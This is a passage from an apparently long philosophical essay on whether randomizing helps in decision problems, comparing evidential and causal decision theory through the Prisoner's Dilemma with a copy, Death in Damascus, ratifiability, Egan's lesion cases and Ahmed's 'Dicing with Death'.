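CDT defects whether or not mixtures are allowed, because defecting yields more whatever the copy does. With pure actions only, EDT cooperates, because the copy does whatever you do, and you each get 3 if you both cooperate but only 1 if you both defect.

Now let each of you cooperate with probability p, using independent devices. You both cooperate with probability p² and both defect with probability (1 − p)². You are the lone defector with probability p(1 − p), and the lone cooperator with the same probability. The value is

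V(m) = 3p² + 10p(1 − p) + 0 · p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

= 1 + 8p − 6p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 11/3, or about 3.67. EDT therefore prefers cooperating two times in three to cooperating for certain.

At that mixture, V(cooperate and m) is 2, less than the 3 that cooperating outright is worth, because the copy might defect. But V(defect and m) is 7, compared with 1 for defecting outright, because if your device selects defection, the copy has probably still cooperated, in which case you get 10.

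This does not happen with every Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Then

V(m) = Rp² + (T + S)p(1 − p) + P(1 − p)²

At p = 1 the slope of this curve is 2R − (T + S). If T + S is greater than 2R, the slope is negative, so the agent gains by lowering p slightly from 1. If T + S is at most 2R, the value at p = 1 exceeds the value at any other p by at least (1 − p)²(R − P), which is positive, and certain cooperation is best. EDT therefore mixes if and only if

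T + S > 2R

and its best probability of cooperating is then

p = (T + S − 2P) / (2(T + S − R − P))

With the payoffs above, T + S is 10 and 2R is 6, so the condition holds. The condition means that two players who took turns exploiting each other would do better on average than two who always cooperated, here getting 5 each instead of 3. Independent devices cannot guarantee that the players act differently. At p = 2/3 the players do so only 4/9 of the time, so mixing captures only part of this gain.

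### Superrationality and the sole claimant

Hofstadter also considered mixtures when he applied superrationality to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but his payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. T + S is therefore 5 and 2R is 6, so the condition fails. The expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, and Hofstadter concluded that rolling a die doesn't improve the outcome in the standard dilemma. He left a version with a stronger temptation as an exercise for readers.

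Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, so a theory that uses only rankings must treat both versions of the dilemma the same way. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives a formal account of superrationality for symmetric games. It allows only pure strategies, so players who must choose alike can reach only the outcomes on the diagonal of the payoff table, and each picks the strategy that leads to the best of these. Because it uses payoffs only to rank outcomes, both versions have the same solution, mutual cooperation. Valuing mixed strategies requires utilities whose differences are meaningful, and mixing lets superrational players reach outcomes off the diagonal while still choosing the same strategy.

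Only those outcomes matter in the Platonia dilemma, where a billion dollars goes to a sole claimant and the best mixture is to apply with probability 1/20. A player whose device selects "apply" wins if the other nineteen devices do not, which has probability (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.377. V(apply and m) is therefore about $377 million and V(refrain and m) is zero, so the decomposition gives the mixture a value of one twentieth of $377 million, or about $19 million. Hofstadter's general result is that N players should each apply with probability 1/N. As N grows, the chance of a winner falls towards 1/e, just under 37 per cent.

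Some people asked Hofstadter why a player should not apply anyway after a bad roll. He replied that someone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. For players who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls a die and immediately and irrevocably acts on the result.

An EDT agent who can reconsider needs something like that button in our Prisoner's Dilemma too. Suppose your device selects cooperation. Following it is worth 2. Defecting with probability 3/8 instead is worth about 2.56, even if the copy does the same whenever its own device selects cooperation. But if you both revise your plans this way, each of you cooperates with an overall probability of only 5/12, and the value of the whole plan falls from 3.67 to 3.29.

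Hofstadter also asked twenty friends to play a single round of his Prisoner's Dilemma against one another for money. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, one of whom decided by tossing a coin. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Everyone would have received $57 if all twenty had cooperated.

In Hofstadter's "Luring Lottery", readers of *Scientific American* could enter as many times as they liked for a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people would consider the problem seriously, and calculated that each of them should roll a die with about 6,667 sides and enter once if it landed on a chosen side. The expected prize would then be nearly $520,000. Instead he received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, while others claimed numbers so large that the prize was effectively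 zero. A few readers wrote that they had rolled a die and lost.

These results are evidence against treating other people as copies, at least in games like these. They do not affect the calculation for agents who are copies. EDT can also account for weaker correlations by using the agent's actual conditional probabilities.

### Whether the chance device creates a new situation

A defender of EDT can object that each of these changes of verdict involves two different situations, rather than two descriptions of the same one. The objection has some force in Newcomb's problem. The usual two-row table can become three different problems, depending on the predictor's rule, and EDT prefers a mixture only under the threshold rule. That preference is no evidence that EDT's recommendation in the original table was wrong.

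Nozick's rule prevents the difficulty by making mixtures worse than one-boxing for EDT and worse than two-boxing for CDT, so neither theory's verdict changes. Neal thinks the rule is unmotivated. He compares it to a predictor who leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms in deliberating, and he sees no reason to prohibit a method of choosing that people commonly use in games. His complaint is fair if the problem is meant to describe a situation that someone might face. If the aim is only to separate EDT from CDT, the rule has a purpose, although Aaronson's rule achieves the same thing without penalizing people who randomize.

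The objection is weaker if the agent could have randomized all along. An actual predictor would respond in some way to an agent who randomizes, even if the philosopher who wrote the table never said how. The original list of options was then incomplete, and the longer list includes what the table left out. EDT's verdict on the original list holds only if EDT would not have ranked one of the missing options highest.

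Copies provide a better test than predictors because we don't have to invent a rule for how they respond. If you toss a coin, an exact copy in the same position also tosses one, and the payoff table already covers every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only further assumption is that the two randomizing devices are independent. If they always give the same result, you and the copy always act alike, so cooperating with probability p is worth 3p + (1 − p), and EDT cooperates for certain whether the options are pure actions or mixed strategies.

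### What recent work assumes about randomizing

Authors differ on whether to let agents randomize. MacDermott and colleagues usually restrict agents to deterministic policies, which they describe as the convention in decision theory. They model a stochastic policy by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it decides. This changes the problem for EDT as they define it, because their formula conditions on what the agent has observed. An EDT agent that has seen the random number compares the actions available at that point, rather than the mixtures it could have adopted beforehand. The two comparisons can favour different behaviour, as the revised plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

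An earlier paper, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009), has the player choose the probability of taking both boxes and distinguishes two readings of the problem. On the first, the probability that the prediction is correct given each final choice is fixed. The expected payoff is then a weighted average of the values of the two pure actions, as with a predictor of outcomes, so mixing cannot be strictly better than the best pure action. On the second, the prediction is independent of the choice, and the player should take both boxes. Neal objects that independence removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Neither reading covers a predictor who responds to the probability the player chooses.

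Neal thinks participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomize, because the usual arguments favour one choice or the other and someone who is indifferent can pick either. He therefore thinks most discussions can ignore randomization. This is reasonable under Nozick's rule or Aaronson's, but an EDT agent has a reason to randomize under the threshold rule.

Authors who allow randomizing often assume that the randomizing devices are independent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes this assumption and gives an example of what happens without it. An agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. The predictor has simulated the agent, and if the simulated agent took a box, the predictor put $3 in the other one. If the agent and its simulation can randomize independently, the best policy to adopt in advance is to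 pick a box at random, for an average profit of $0.50. If their choices have to match, every purchase loses $1 and the best policy is to decline. EDT's recommendation changes similarly in Death in Damascus, where *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) derives that the agent should use a coin that Death cannot predict.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) objects to relying on independent randomization in a theory of learning. Some agents might not have access to it, and the paper considers it odd for such a theory to depend on these situations currently being rare or unimportant. The point also applies to defences of EDT that give its agents coins. Such a defence works for agents who have independent coins but doesn't change EDT's verdicts for other agents.

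Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, often includes the agent's probabilities in the definition of the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments where rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy. They showed that agents who learn a value for each action can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who supposes that it has adopted the policy still finds it at least as good as every alternative. The mixture that EDT prefers in our Prisoner's Dilemma is not ratifiable, because if the agent supposes that both it and the copy have adopted the mixture, defecting is worth 7 and cooperating is worth 2.

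## Stable choice in causal decision theory: Death in Damascus

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, a coin makes no difference to the choice under CDT, because one pure action is better whatever the copy or the predictor has done. Mixtures matter more in CDT when neither action has this advantage and choosing either one is evidence that the other would have been better.

### The appointment in Aleppo

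Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard example in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT. They adapted an old story, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces back to at least the ninth century. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

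In the decision problem, Death works from an appointment book that names a city for each person. The entries are weeks old and based on highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be. The man knows all this and can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

CDT treats the entry in the book as something he can no longer affect. If he thinks the entry is probably Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo. But his decision to go to Aleppo is strong evidence that the entry is Aleppo, and once he takes this into account, CDT favours Damascus. If he then decides to stay in Damascus, that decision is strong evidence that the entry is Damascus, and CDT favours Aleppo again.

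Jeffrey introduced the term "ratifiable" for choices that do not undermine themselves in this way, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His definition was informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes it precise. In the notation used above for CDT, the value of an option B on the supposition that the agent has chosen A is

U(B | A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · u(B, K)

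and A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The supposition changes the agent's beliefs about which dependency hypothesis is true, and the formula then compares the options by what each would cause.

When B is A itself, the formula gives EDT's value, V(A), so it differs from EDT only in how it values the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she will one-box expects the million to be in the box. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing is unratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because it is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing when she supposes that she will two-box.

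In Death in Damascus, suppose that death has a utility of −100 and survival has a utility of 0, and that the predictions are practically certain. If we suppose that the man stays, staying is worth −100 and going is worth 0. The values are reversed if we suppose that he goes, so neither city is ratifiable.

### Harper's argument for the mixture

Harper (1986) argues in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that only ratifiable options are rational. Committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is a mistake. Harper's rule is to discard the unratifiable options, then choose whichever of the rest has the highest expected utility by the agent's current beliefs. If no option is ratifiable, he regards the case as pathological and accepts that CDT gives no recommendation.

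This rule gives no answer in the two-row version of Death in Damascus. Harper gets an answer by letting the man toss a coin to decide. He assumes that Death can predict the probabilities the man adopts but not the result of the toss. If the man adopts a fair coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying, going and tossing are then each worth −50, so tossing the fair coin is ratifiable. Tossing a biased coin is not ratifiable, because Death will go to the city the coin favours and the man would do better to go to the other.

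Harper does not find the need for a coin suspicious. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure actions, and game theorists do not conclude that looking for equilibria was wrong. He thinks the instability in Death in Damascus is the same phenomenon, and that rejecting CDT because of it would be equally unwarranted.

### When the cities are unequal

With equal payoffs, EDT also picks the fair coin, so the example does not show what ratifiability requires beyond a good expected result. An unequal version does. Let death be worth 0, survival in Aleppo 10 and survival in Damascus 8:

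| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 8 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Suppose that you go to Aleppo with probability a, and that Death goes there with the same probability, independently of how your device lands. Once you have adopted this mixture, going outright is worth 10(1 − a) and staying outright is worth 8a. Linearity holds once Death's probabilities are fixed, so a mixture of the two cities is ratifiable only if these values are equal:

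10(1 − a) = 8a, so a = 5/9

Going, staying and every mixture are then worth 40/9, or about 4.44.

EDT compares mixtures by a different calculation, in which Death's probability changes along with yours:

V(m) = a · 10(1 − a) + (1 − a) · 8a = 18a(1 − a)

This is highest at a = 1/2, where it is 4.5.

| Mixture supposed | Go outright | Stay outright | The mixture itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
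| a = 5/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

The fair coin has the better average result but is unratifiable, because someone who has adopted it would gain 0.5 by going to Aleppo outright.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, gives a game-theoretic reason to prefer ratifiability, which tests a strategy and its rivals against the same response by the opponent. The other method tests each strategy against the opponent's response to that strategy, as if he saw your move before choosing his. In a game of chicken, both drivers should drive straight on under that method, each expecting the other to swerve.

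Gibbard compares this to claiming a prize. Someone who is good at arithmetic has won $58 and $67 and can collect only by marking the correct total. She can be confident that if she is going to mark $130, then $130 is the total, but this is no reason to mark $130. A defender of EDT can reply that the comparison does not settle the matter here, because people who toss fair coins against this Death get 4.5 on average, while Harper's followers get 4.44. The same dispute arises over one-boxing, where the difference in payoffs is larger.

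CDT and EDT can also recommend the same mixture. Harper discusses an objection by Reed Richter, who imagined a partner whom you expect to choose as you do. You each get 10 if you both pick the first option, 100 if you pick differently, and −1,000 if you both pick the second. With pure actions only, EDT picks the first option, but CDT cannot settle on it, because if your partner picks the first, you would get 100 by picking the second. Harper proposes picking the first option with probability 0.9244, which is ratifiable and worth about 16.8. EDT recommends the same mixture, because the payoff for differing is the same whichever of you picks the first option. In the unequal Death in Damascus, the two ways of surviving have different payoffs, so the two theories recommend different mixtures.

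The ratifiable mixture also depends on how Death responds. In Harper's own unequal version, staying is worth 5 more wherever Death goes, because the man can visit his mother. Harper still recommends a fair coin, because its expected value is −47.5 wherever Death goes. But if Death's probabilities match the man's, as in our version, a man who has adopted the fair coin values staying at −45 and going at −50. The fair coin is then unratifiable, and the ratifiable mixture gives staying a probability of 0.525.

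### When Death foresees where you end up

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, thinks Harper's assumption about Death misses the point of the story, which is that nobody is supposed to be able to cheat Death. If Death foresaw only the mixture, anyone with a coin could have an even chance of doing so. Plommer therefore treats Death as a predictor of outcomes.

Suppose you adopt the 5/9 mixture against a Death of this kind. You should be 5/9 confident that he is in Aleppo, since you are 5/9 confident that you will go there. Going outright is worth 10 × 4/9 = 4.44, and staying outright is worth 8 × 5/9 = 4.44. But the mixture is worth 0, because Death will be wherever the device sends you. Any other mixture that gives both cities some probability is also worth 0, which is less than the value of going or staying outright. The remedy therefore fails, because no option in the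 mixed extension is ratifiable.

The mixture is worth less than both of its components because the device is no longer independent of the state. Plommer illustrates this with a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A bet that Tim is a cat and a bet that he is a dog are both fair. But if you have to bet "dog" when Tom is a cat and "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. A mixture of two fair bets is fair only if the method of selecting between them is independent of which bet wins.

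He then generalizes the result. Let A and B be two unratifiable pure actions, and let m select A with probability p. If the evidence comes entirely from the action performed, and it makes no difference whether a device selected it, then

U(m | m) = p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(B | B)

U(A | m) = p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(A | B)

The value of choosing A outright exceeds the value of the mixture by (1 − p) · [U(A | B) − U(B | B)]. The bracketed term is positive because B is unratifiable, so choosing A outright is always better than the mixture. A parallel calculation shows that choosing B outright is also better than the mixture.

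A causal theorist might resist this by valuing the toss using only the device's chances. If Death is already in Aleppo, the device has a four in nine chance of sending you to Damascus, where you would live. Plommer replies that this calculation contradicts what you believe. You are certain that you will use the device and that you will die, so you should also be certain that you would die if you used it. His reply relies on a principle that most accounts of such conditionals accept, which is that if two things are both true, the second would be true if the first were.

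### Egan's cases

Much of the recent argument about mixtures concerns unstable cases that Andy Egan proposed in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot and would gain a lot by killing him, but a failed attempt would be very bad for her. A certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and thinks he is probably not one, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press the button.

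Egan claims that, under CDT, Mary should shoot because she initially thinks she is unlikely to have the lesion. He thinks shooting is plainly irrational, since anyone who shoots should expect to miss.

*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives a version of Murder Lesion with numbers. Shooting is worth −10 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining is worth 0. In the population, 30 per cent have the lesion. Of these, 70 per cent shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Shooting is initially worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who refrain. Shooting is therefore worth −5 on the supposition that you shoot and 7.5 on the supposition that you refrain. Since refraining is worth 0 either way, neither option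 is ratifiable.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) and David Wallace (2010) answered Egan by arguing that in these cases some mixed decision leaves the agent with no reason to change her mind. Arntzenius's guiding idea is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision.

Plommer's charge is that this answer miscalculates whenever the evidence comes from the action itself. His main example is the Psychopath Button, with utilities of −100 for dying, 10 for surviving in a world without psychopaths and 0 for not pressing. Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he does not. Arntzenius's method tells him to press with probability 1/22, which makes his overall probability of being a psychopath 1/11. Pressing outright is then worth 0, the same as not pressing, and Arntzenius takes the mixture to be worth 0 as well. But if the device does select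 pressing, Paul is 95 per cent likely to be a psychopath. The mixture is therefore worth

1/22 × [0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10] = −4.3

and both pure actions are better. Plommer accepts Wallace's treatment of predictors of probabilities, where averaging the components is correct. His objection to Wallace concerns the Psychopath Button alone, since Wallace himself says that Paul's evidence depends only on which button he ends up pressing.

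One might object that the result of a coin toss cannot depend on who has a lesion. Plommer answers that if the result is no evidence about Paul's mind, the case no longer fits the stipulation that his action is evidence about it. This is right about the case as stated, but the stipulation is hard to believe of a real coin. Joyce concludes, more naturally, that tossing does not change the probability of the lesion, so his objection to mixtures is quite different from Plommer's. If the probability remains 0.3, shooting outright is still worth 4, and a mixture that shoots with probability p is worth 4p. No mixture is as good as shooting, so none is ratifiable.

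Gibbard has a third possibility, in an example about a gene that makes people reckless and also makes smoking dangerous for them. The higher the chance of smoking that someone gives himself, the more likely he is to have the gene. Here a fact of biology behaves like a predictor of probabilities. The three assumptions give different results for a mixture that shoots with probability 0.6 in Joyce's version of Murder Lesion:

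| What indicates the lesion | Probability of lesion | Shoot outright | Refrain outright | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability adopted | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The action performed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| The decision to shoot, but not a toss | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The mixture is ratifiable only under the assumption in the first row. The result in the third row also depends on how common the lesion is assumed to be. If half the population had it, shooting, refraining and every independent toss would be worth 0, so all the mixtures would be ratifiable. Egan's short descriptions do not specify which assumption to use, and CDT's verdict on the mixed extension remains open without one.

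### Uncertainty during deliberation

A probability of 5/9 can also describe a man who has no coin and is undecided. By Zollman's criterion, this is not a mixed strategy, because he has not chosen to be uncertain. Indecision and mixed strategies are easy to confuse in the literature on Death in Damascus because they often involve the same probabilities.

Skyrms developed a model of how such a man's beliefs change as he deliberates. At each stage he calculates the causal expected utility of his options. He becomes more confident that he will take an option if it is better than his current prospects as a whole, and less confident if it is worse, and he revises his beliefs about Death to match. Suppose that in the unequal version he starts with a probability of 1/2 for each city. Aleppo is worth 5 and Damascus 4, so he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo. If his probability of going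 there reaches 0.6, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 4.8, so he becomes less confident. He has no reason to change his probabilities further only when the two cities are worth the same, which happens when his probability of going to Aleppo is 5/9.

Joyce gives one rule for the size of the steps, which is to multiply the probability of each option by its utility and divide by the value of the current prospects. Here that takes the man to 5/9 in a single step from any starting point short of certainty, because

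a · 10(1 − a) / [18a(1 − a)] = 5/9

Other rules can make him swing back and forth first.

Skyrms also derives such probabilities without modelling the steps. If an agent is sure that she will maximize expected utility and knows how she would break a tie, she must be sure that she will choose something ratifiable. If her only options are two unratifiable actions, she cannot consistently be sure both that she will maximize expected utility and how she would break a tie. If she is sure only that she will maximize, exactly one set of beliefs is consistent. In Skyrms's "mean demon" example, she loses 50 if caught after one action and 100 if caught after the other, so she must give the actions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively.

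Philosophers disagree about what the man should do when he reaches this state. According to Armendt, Arntzenius holds that to act in a state of belief is to perform the corresponding mixture. Harper similarly suggests that if someone had reasoned himself into an even balance between the cities and then had to choose on a whim, he would in effect be a chance device himself.

Joyce distinguishes the two. He thinks CDT should guide action only once the agent has used all the available evidence, including evidence of her own inclinations. In Murder Lesion, this requires her to assign the lesion a probability of 1/2, at which shooting and refraining are both worth 0. She may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin. Her probability of shooting depends on how she revises her other beliefs. If she holds fixed the probability of the lesion given each action, her probability of shooting is 0.6. If she instead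 holds fixed the probability of each action given the lesion, it is 0.4. Both actions are equally good in either case, so it would be odd to treat either figure as a recommended bias for a coin.

Armendt requires even less of the agent, because he thinks CDT recommends whatever is best by her beliefs when she acts, whether or not she has finished deliberating. On this view, Egan's objection combines a recommendation based on Mary's earlier beliefs with the beliefs she holds later. She should shoot if she still thinks she lacks the lesion, and refrain once her intention to shoot has convinced her that she has it. Deliberation also takes time, so a traveller who can see that it will end in a tie may as well just pick.

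On these accounts, it matters less which options are available. Joyce permits someone who has reached the balance to choose either city, with or without a coin. Harper's rule, by contrast, makes no recommendation without a coin and forbids both cities once a ratifiable coin is available. Joyce and Armendt accept that Joyce's position leads to foreseeable regret, since a man who settles on Aleppo will come to expect Death there and wish that he had stayed. Plommer adds that if Death foresees outcomes, nobody can avoid regret, and rationality cannot require what nobody can do. But he corrects Joyce by arguing that, against a predictor of outcomes, the pure actions are permissible and the mixture is not, because it is worth less than they are.

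Learning by trial and error can reach the same policy as deliberation. The theorem of Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learning applies to a program that learns a value for each action and faces our unequal Death repeatedly. If its policy remained at 1/2, its trips to Aleppo would bring 5 on average and its stays in Damascus 4, so it would start to favour Aleppo. The only policy it could settle on is the ratifiable one, 5/9, which averages 4.44 a round, although keeping to 1/2 would average 4.5. The theorem does not guarantee that the program will settle at all.

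### A mixture no better than its parts

Even against a predictor of probabilities, CDT gives you no reason to keep to the ratifiable mixture once you have chosen it. If you have adopted 5/9, then going to Aleppo outright, staying in Damascus and tossing a fair coin are all worth 4.44. Gibbard calls a strategy of this kind uniquely but weakly self-ratifying. It is the only strategy that still looks best once you have adopted it, but every other strategy then looks equally good.

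Gibbard was responding to Edward McClennen, who accepted the usual mixed solutions for zero-sum games but thought that expected utility could not justify them. McClennen concluded that playing against a rational opponent requires a different kind of reasoning from playing against nature. Gibbard's smoking example is an objection to that conclusion because it has a strategy of the same strange kind, even though nobody in it is trying to outguess the smoker. The difficulty arises whenever a choice is evidence about something that it cannot affect.

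Harper would reply that the alternatives fail a test that the mixture passes. If you switch to a fair coin, you will expect Death to have foreseen it, and you will then prefer to go to Aleppo. This shows that the alternatives are unstable, but it does not make them worse from the standpoint of someone who currently has the 5/9 mixture. Since switching would not lower that person's expected utility, even a tiny penalty for using the device would make the mixture unratifiable. Skyrms lists such a penalty among the reasons why we cannot assume that adding mixtures will produce a ratifiable option.

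A second reply appeals to safety. Harper points out that with equal payoffs the fair coin guarantees an expected −50 whatever Death does. In the unequal version, however, the safest mixture is not the ratifiable one. The safest mixture assigns Aleppo probability 4/9 and guarantees an expected payoff of 4.44. The ratifiable mixture guarantees only 8 × 4/9, or about 3.56, which is its expected payoff if Death is certain to be in Aleppo.

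Gibbard considers dropping the requirement that anyone randomize. In a game between Dick and Jane, an equilibrium requires only that Dick has the right probabilities for what Jane will do. She might have a definite plan that he does not know. Joyce attributes the same reading of mixed strategies to the game theorist Robert Aumann. On this view Jane may choose any of her best options, so there is no need to explain why she should prefer one exact mixture. Gibbard admits that he has not worked out the theory, and it is harder to apply to the smoker, who has no opponent to be uncertain about him. Joyce uses the agent's own probabilities in place of an opponent's.

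The only way out Gibbard can see for the smoker is that there may be no ideally rational choice. He gives the example of two robots that play *ampeh*, a Ghanaian children's game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid it. If each robot can inspect the other's program and neither can randomize, they cannot both predict each other in time, because then the first would match the other's foot and the second would avoid the match. However powerful a program is, a more powerful one could outguess it. A random device had seemed to offer an escape, but Gibbard suggests that this may have been too good to be true.

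### Adding and removing options

Whether an option is ratifiable depends on its alternatives, so adding or removing an alternative can change which options are ratifiable. In a 1991 paper, Ellery Eells and Harper examined whether ratifiability conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

The ratifiability test on its own satisfies contraction consistency, as long as the agent's conditional beliefs stay the same. Removing options can only remove rivals, so an option that passes on a long list also passes on a shorter one. Harper's full rule is different, as an example from his 1986 paper shows. The example, which is due to Skyrms, has three shells and a reliable predictor who places money under them according to the shell he expects you to take:

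| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

When only pure actions are allowed, shell 1 is the only ratifiable option, so Harper's rule selects it, for a payoff of ten cents. If shell 3 is removed, shell 2 also becomes ratifiable, because shell 1, the only alternative, is worth nothing to someone who is going to take shell 2. If you think there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw shell 2, the second step of the rule ranks shell 2 above shell 1. In that case, the rule selects shell 1 from all three shells but rejects it when the choice is between shells 1 and 2. A defender could reply that shell 3 was relevant all along, because it made taking shell 2 look like a mistake.

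Harper uses the example to show what mixtures add. Taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is ratifiable and worth about $73.33 against a predictor who predicts your probabilities. The rule now selects this mixture over the ten cents unless you are almost certain that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that the rule depends too heavily on mixtures being available. An agent might be unable to randomize or face a heavy penalty for doing so. Harper's rule then gives no recommendation in Death in Damascus and recommends ten cents in the shell game, where Weirich thinks shell 3 is the rational choice. Harper's answer that cases with no ratifiable option are pathological covers Death in Damascus but not the shell game, where shell 1 is ratifiable. Armendt has a related worry about treating the coin as a solution,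 because solving a problem with extra options may not solve the original one.

Weirich proposes a rule that works without mixtures. If B looks better than A to someone who has chosen A, this rules out A only if no chain of similar comparisons leads from B back to A. In Death in Damascus, each city looks better to someone who has chosen the other, so neither is ruled out. The same is true of shells 2 and 3. Among the options that remain, the agent takes the one with the best expected result given that she chooses it. In the shell game this is shell 3, with an expected result of $20. Weirich proves that at least one option always remains when the list is finite, but the full mixed extension contains infinitely many mixtures, so his proof does not cover it.

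## Whether a coin toss answers a counterexample

Harper defended CDT by arguing that Death in Damascus has a stable choice once the man can toss a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Later authors used coins to argue against CDT. In one of their cases, CDT gives an awkward verdict about whether to pay for a coin. In another, a coin would save an agent from losing money, but CDT does not require the agent to use it.

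### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed published the first of these cases in "Dicing with Death" (2014). Death has already predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and he will wait in that city. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin and send you to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. If you decline, Death has almost certainly predicted your city correctly. Lu's "On Dicing with Death" (2018) defends CDT against this case.

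Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee 0.1:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the toss | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Suppose you are undecided and think Death is equally likely to be in either city. Under CDT, going and staying are each worth 5 and the toss is worth 4.9, so you should not pay for the toss. But paying for it cuts your chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2.

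CDT never recommends paying for the toss, whatever the probability that Death is in Damascus. If that probability is q, going is worth 10q and staying is worth 10(1 − q). These values add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, which is what the toss is worth before the fee. Under EDT, going and staying are each worth almost 0, so the toss is worth buying at any fee up to nearly 5. EDT can recommend paying even if Death predicts only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability c about people who refuse the coin, going and staying are each worth 10(1 − c), and EDT recommends paying 0.1 for the toss whenever c is above 0.51.

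In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) value your life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1. Under CDT, the coin is worth 499, while one of the cities is always worth at least 500. They find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would refuse the coin. They allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it, so they add a case with no coin, in which you can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth 500, because you would get to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −1. In either city, survival is worth 1,000 and death 0. Olympus is worse than both cities wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT permits the climb. But Death will be wherever you go, so climbers get 500 and everyone else gets 0.

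This counterexample does not require a coin, but adding one would answer it. If you could toss a free coin to choose between the two cities and Death could not foresee the result, the toss would be ratifiable and worth 500, the same as the climb.

### Indecision as a free coin

One defence of CDT starts from Skyrms's model of deliberation. Lu shows that in Ahmed's case, deliberation can settle only where you give each city a probability of 1/2 and the merchant's coin toss a probability of 0. Joyce's view then permits you to go to either city, or to toss a coin that costs nothing. If Harper is right that an evenly balanced person is in effect a chance device, you can already randomize without paying the merchant. Lu adds that you could toss the penny you would have paid him.

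This works only if Death cannot foresee how you will break the tie. Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* (2017) separates the possibilities. With our fee, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the toss nor the tie-break | 5 | 4.9 |
| The toss but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the toss | 0 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz concludes that the first two rows are counterexamples to EDT. This seems unfair to EDT, since CDT does better in these rows only because its followers can break ties in a way that Death cannot foresee, while EDT's followers cannot. Such a tie-break is a free coin, and if it is listed as an option, EDT values it at 5 and recommends it.

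Schwarz argues that in the third row, the case Ahmed has in mind, CDT does not recommend indecision after all. If Death can foresee your tie-break, you are certain to die while you remain undecided between the cities, so being undecided is worth 0. Going and staying are each worth 5, and tossing the coin is worth 4.9. In Skyrms's model, deliberation cannot end in a state that is worse than one of the options. It also cannot end with a firm decision to toss, because going outright would then be worth 5, more than the toss. So no decision is stable, and neither is any state of indecision.

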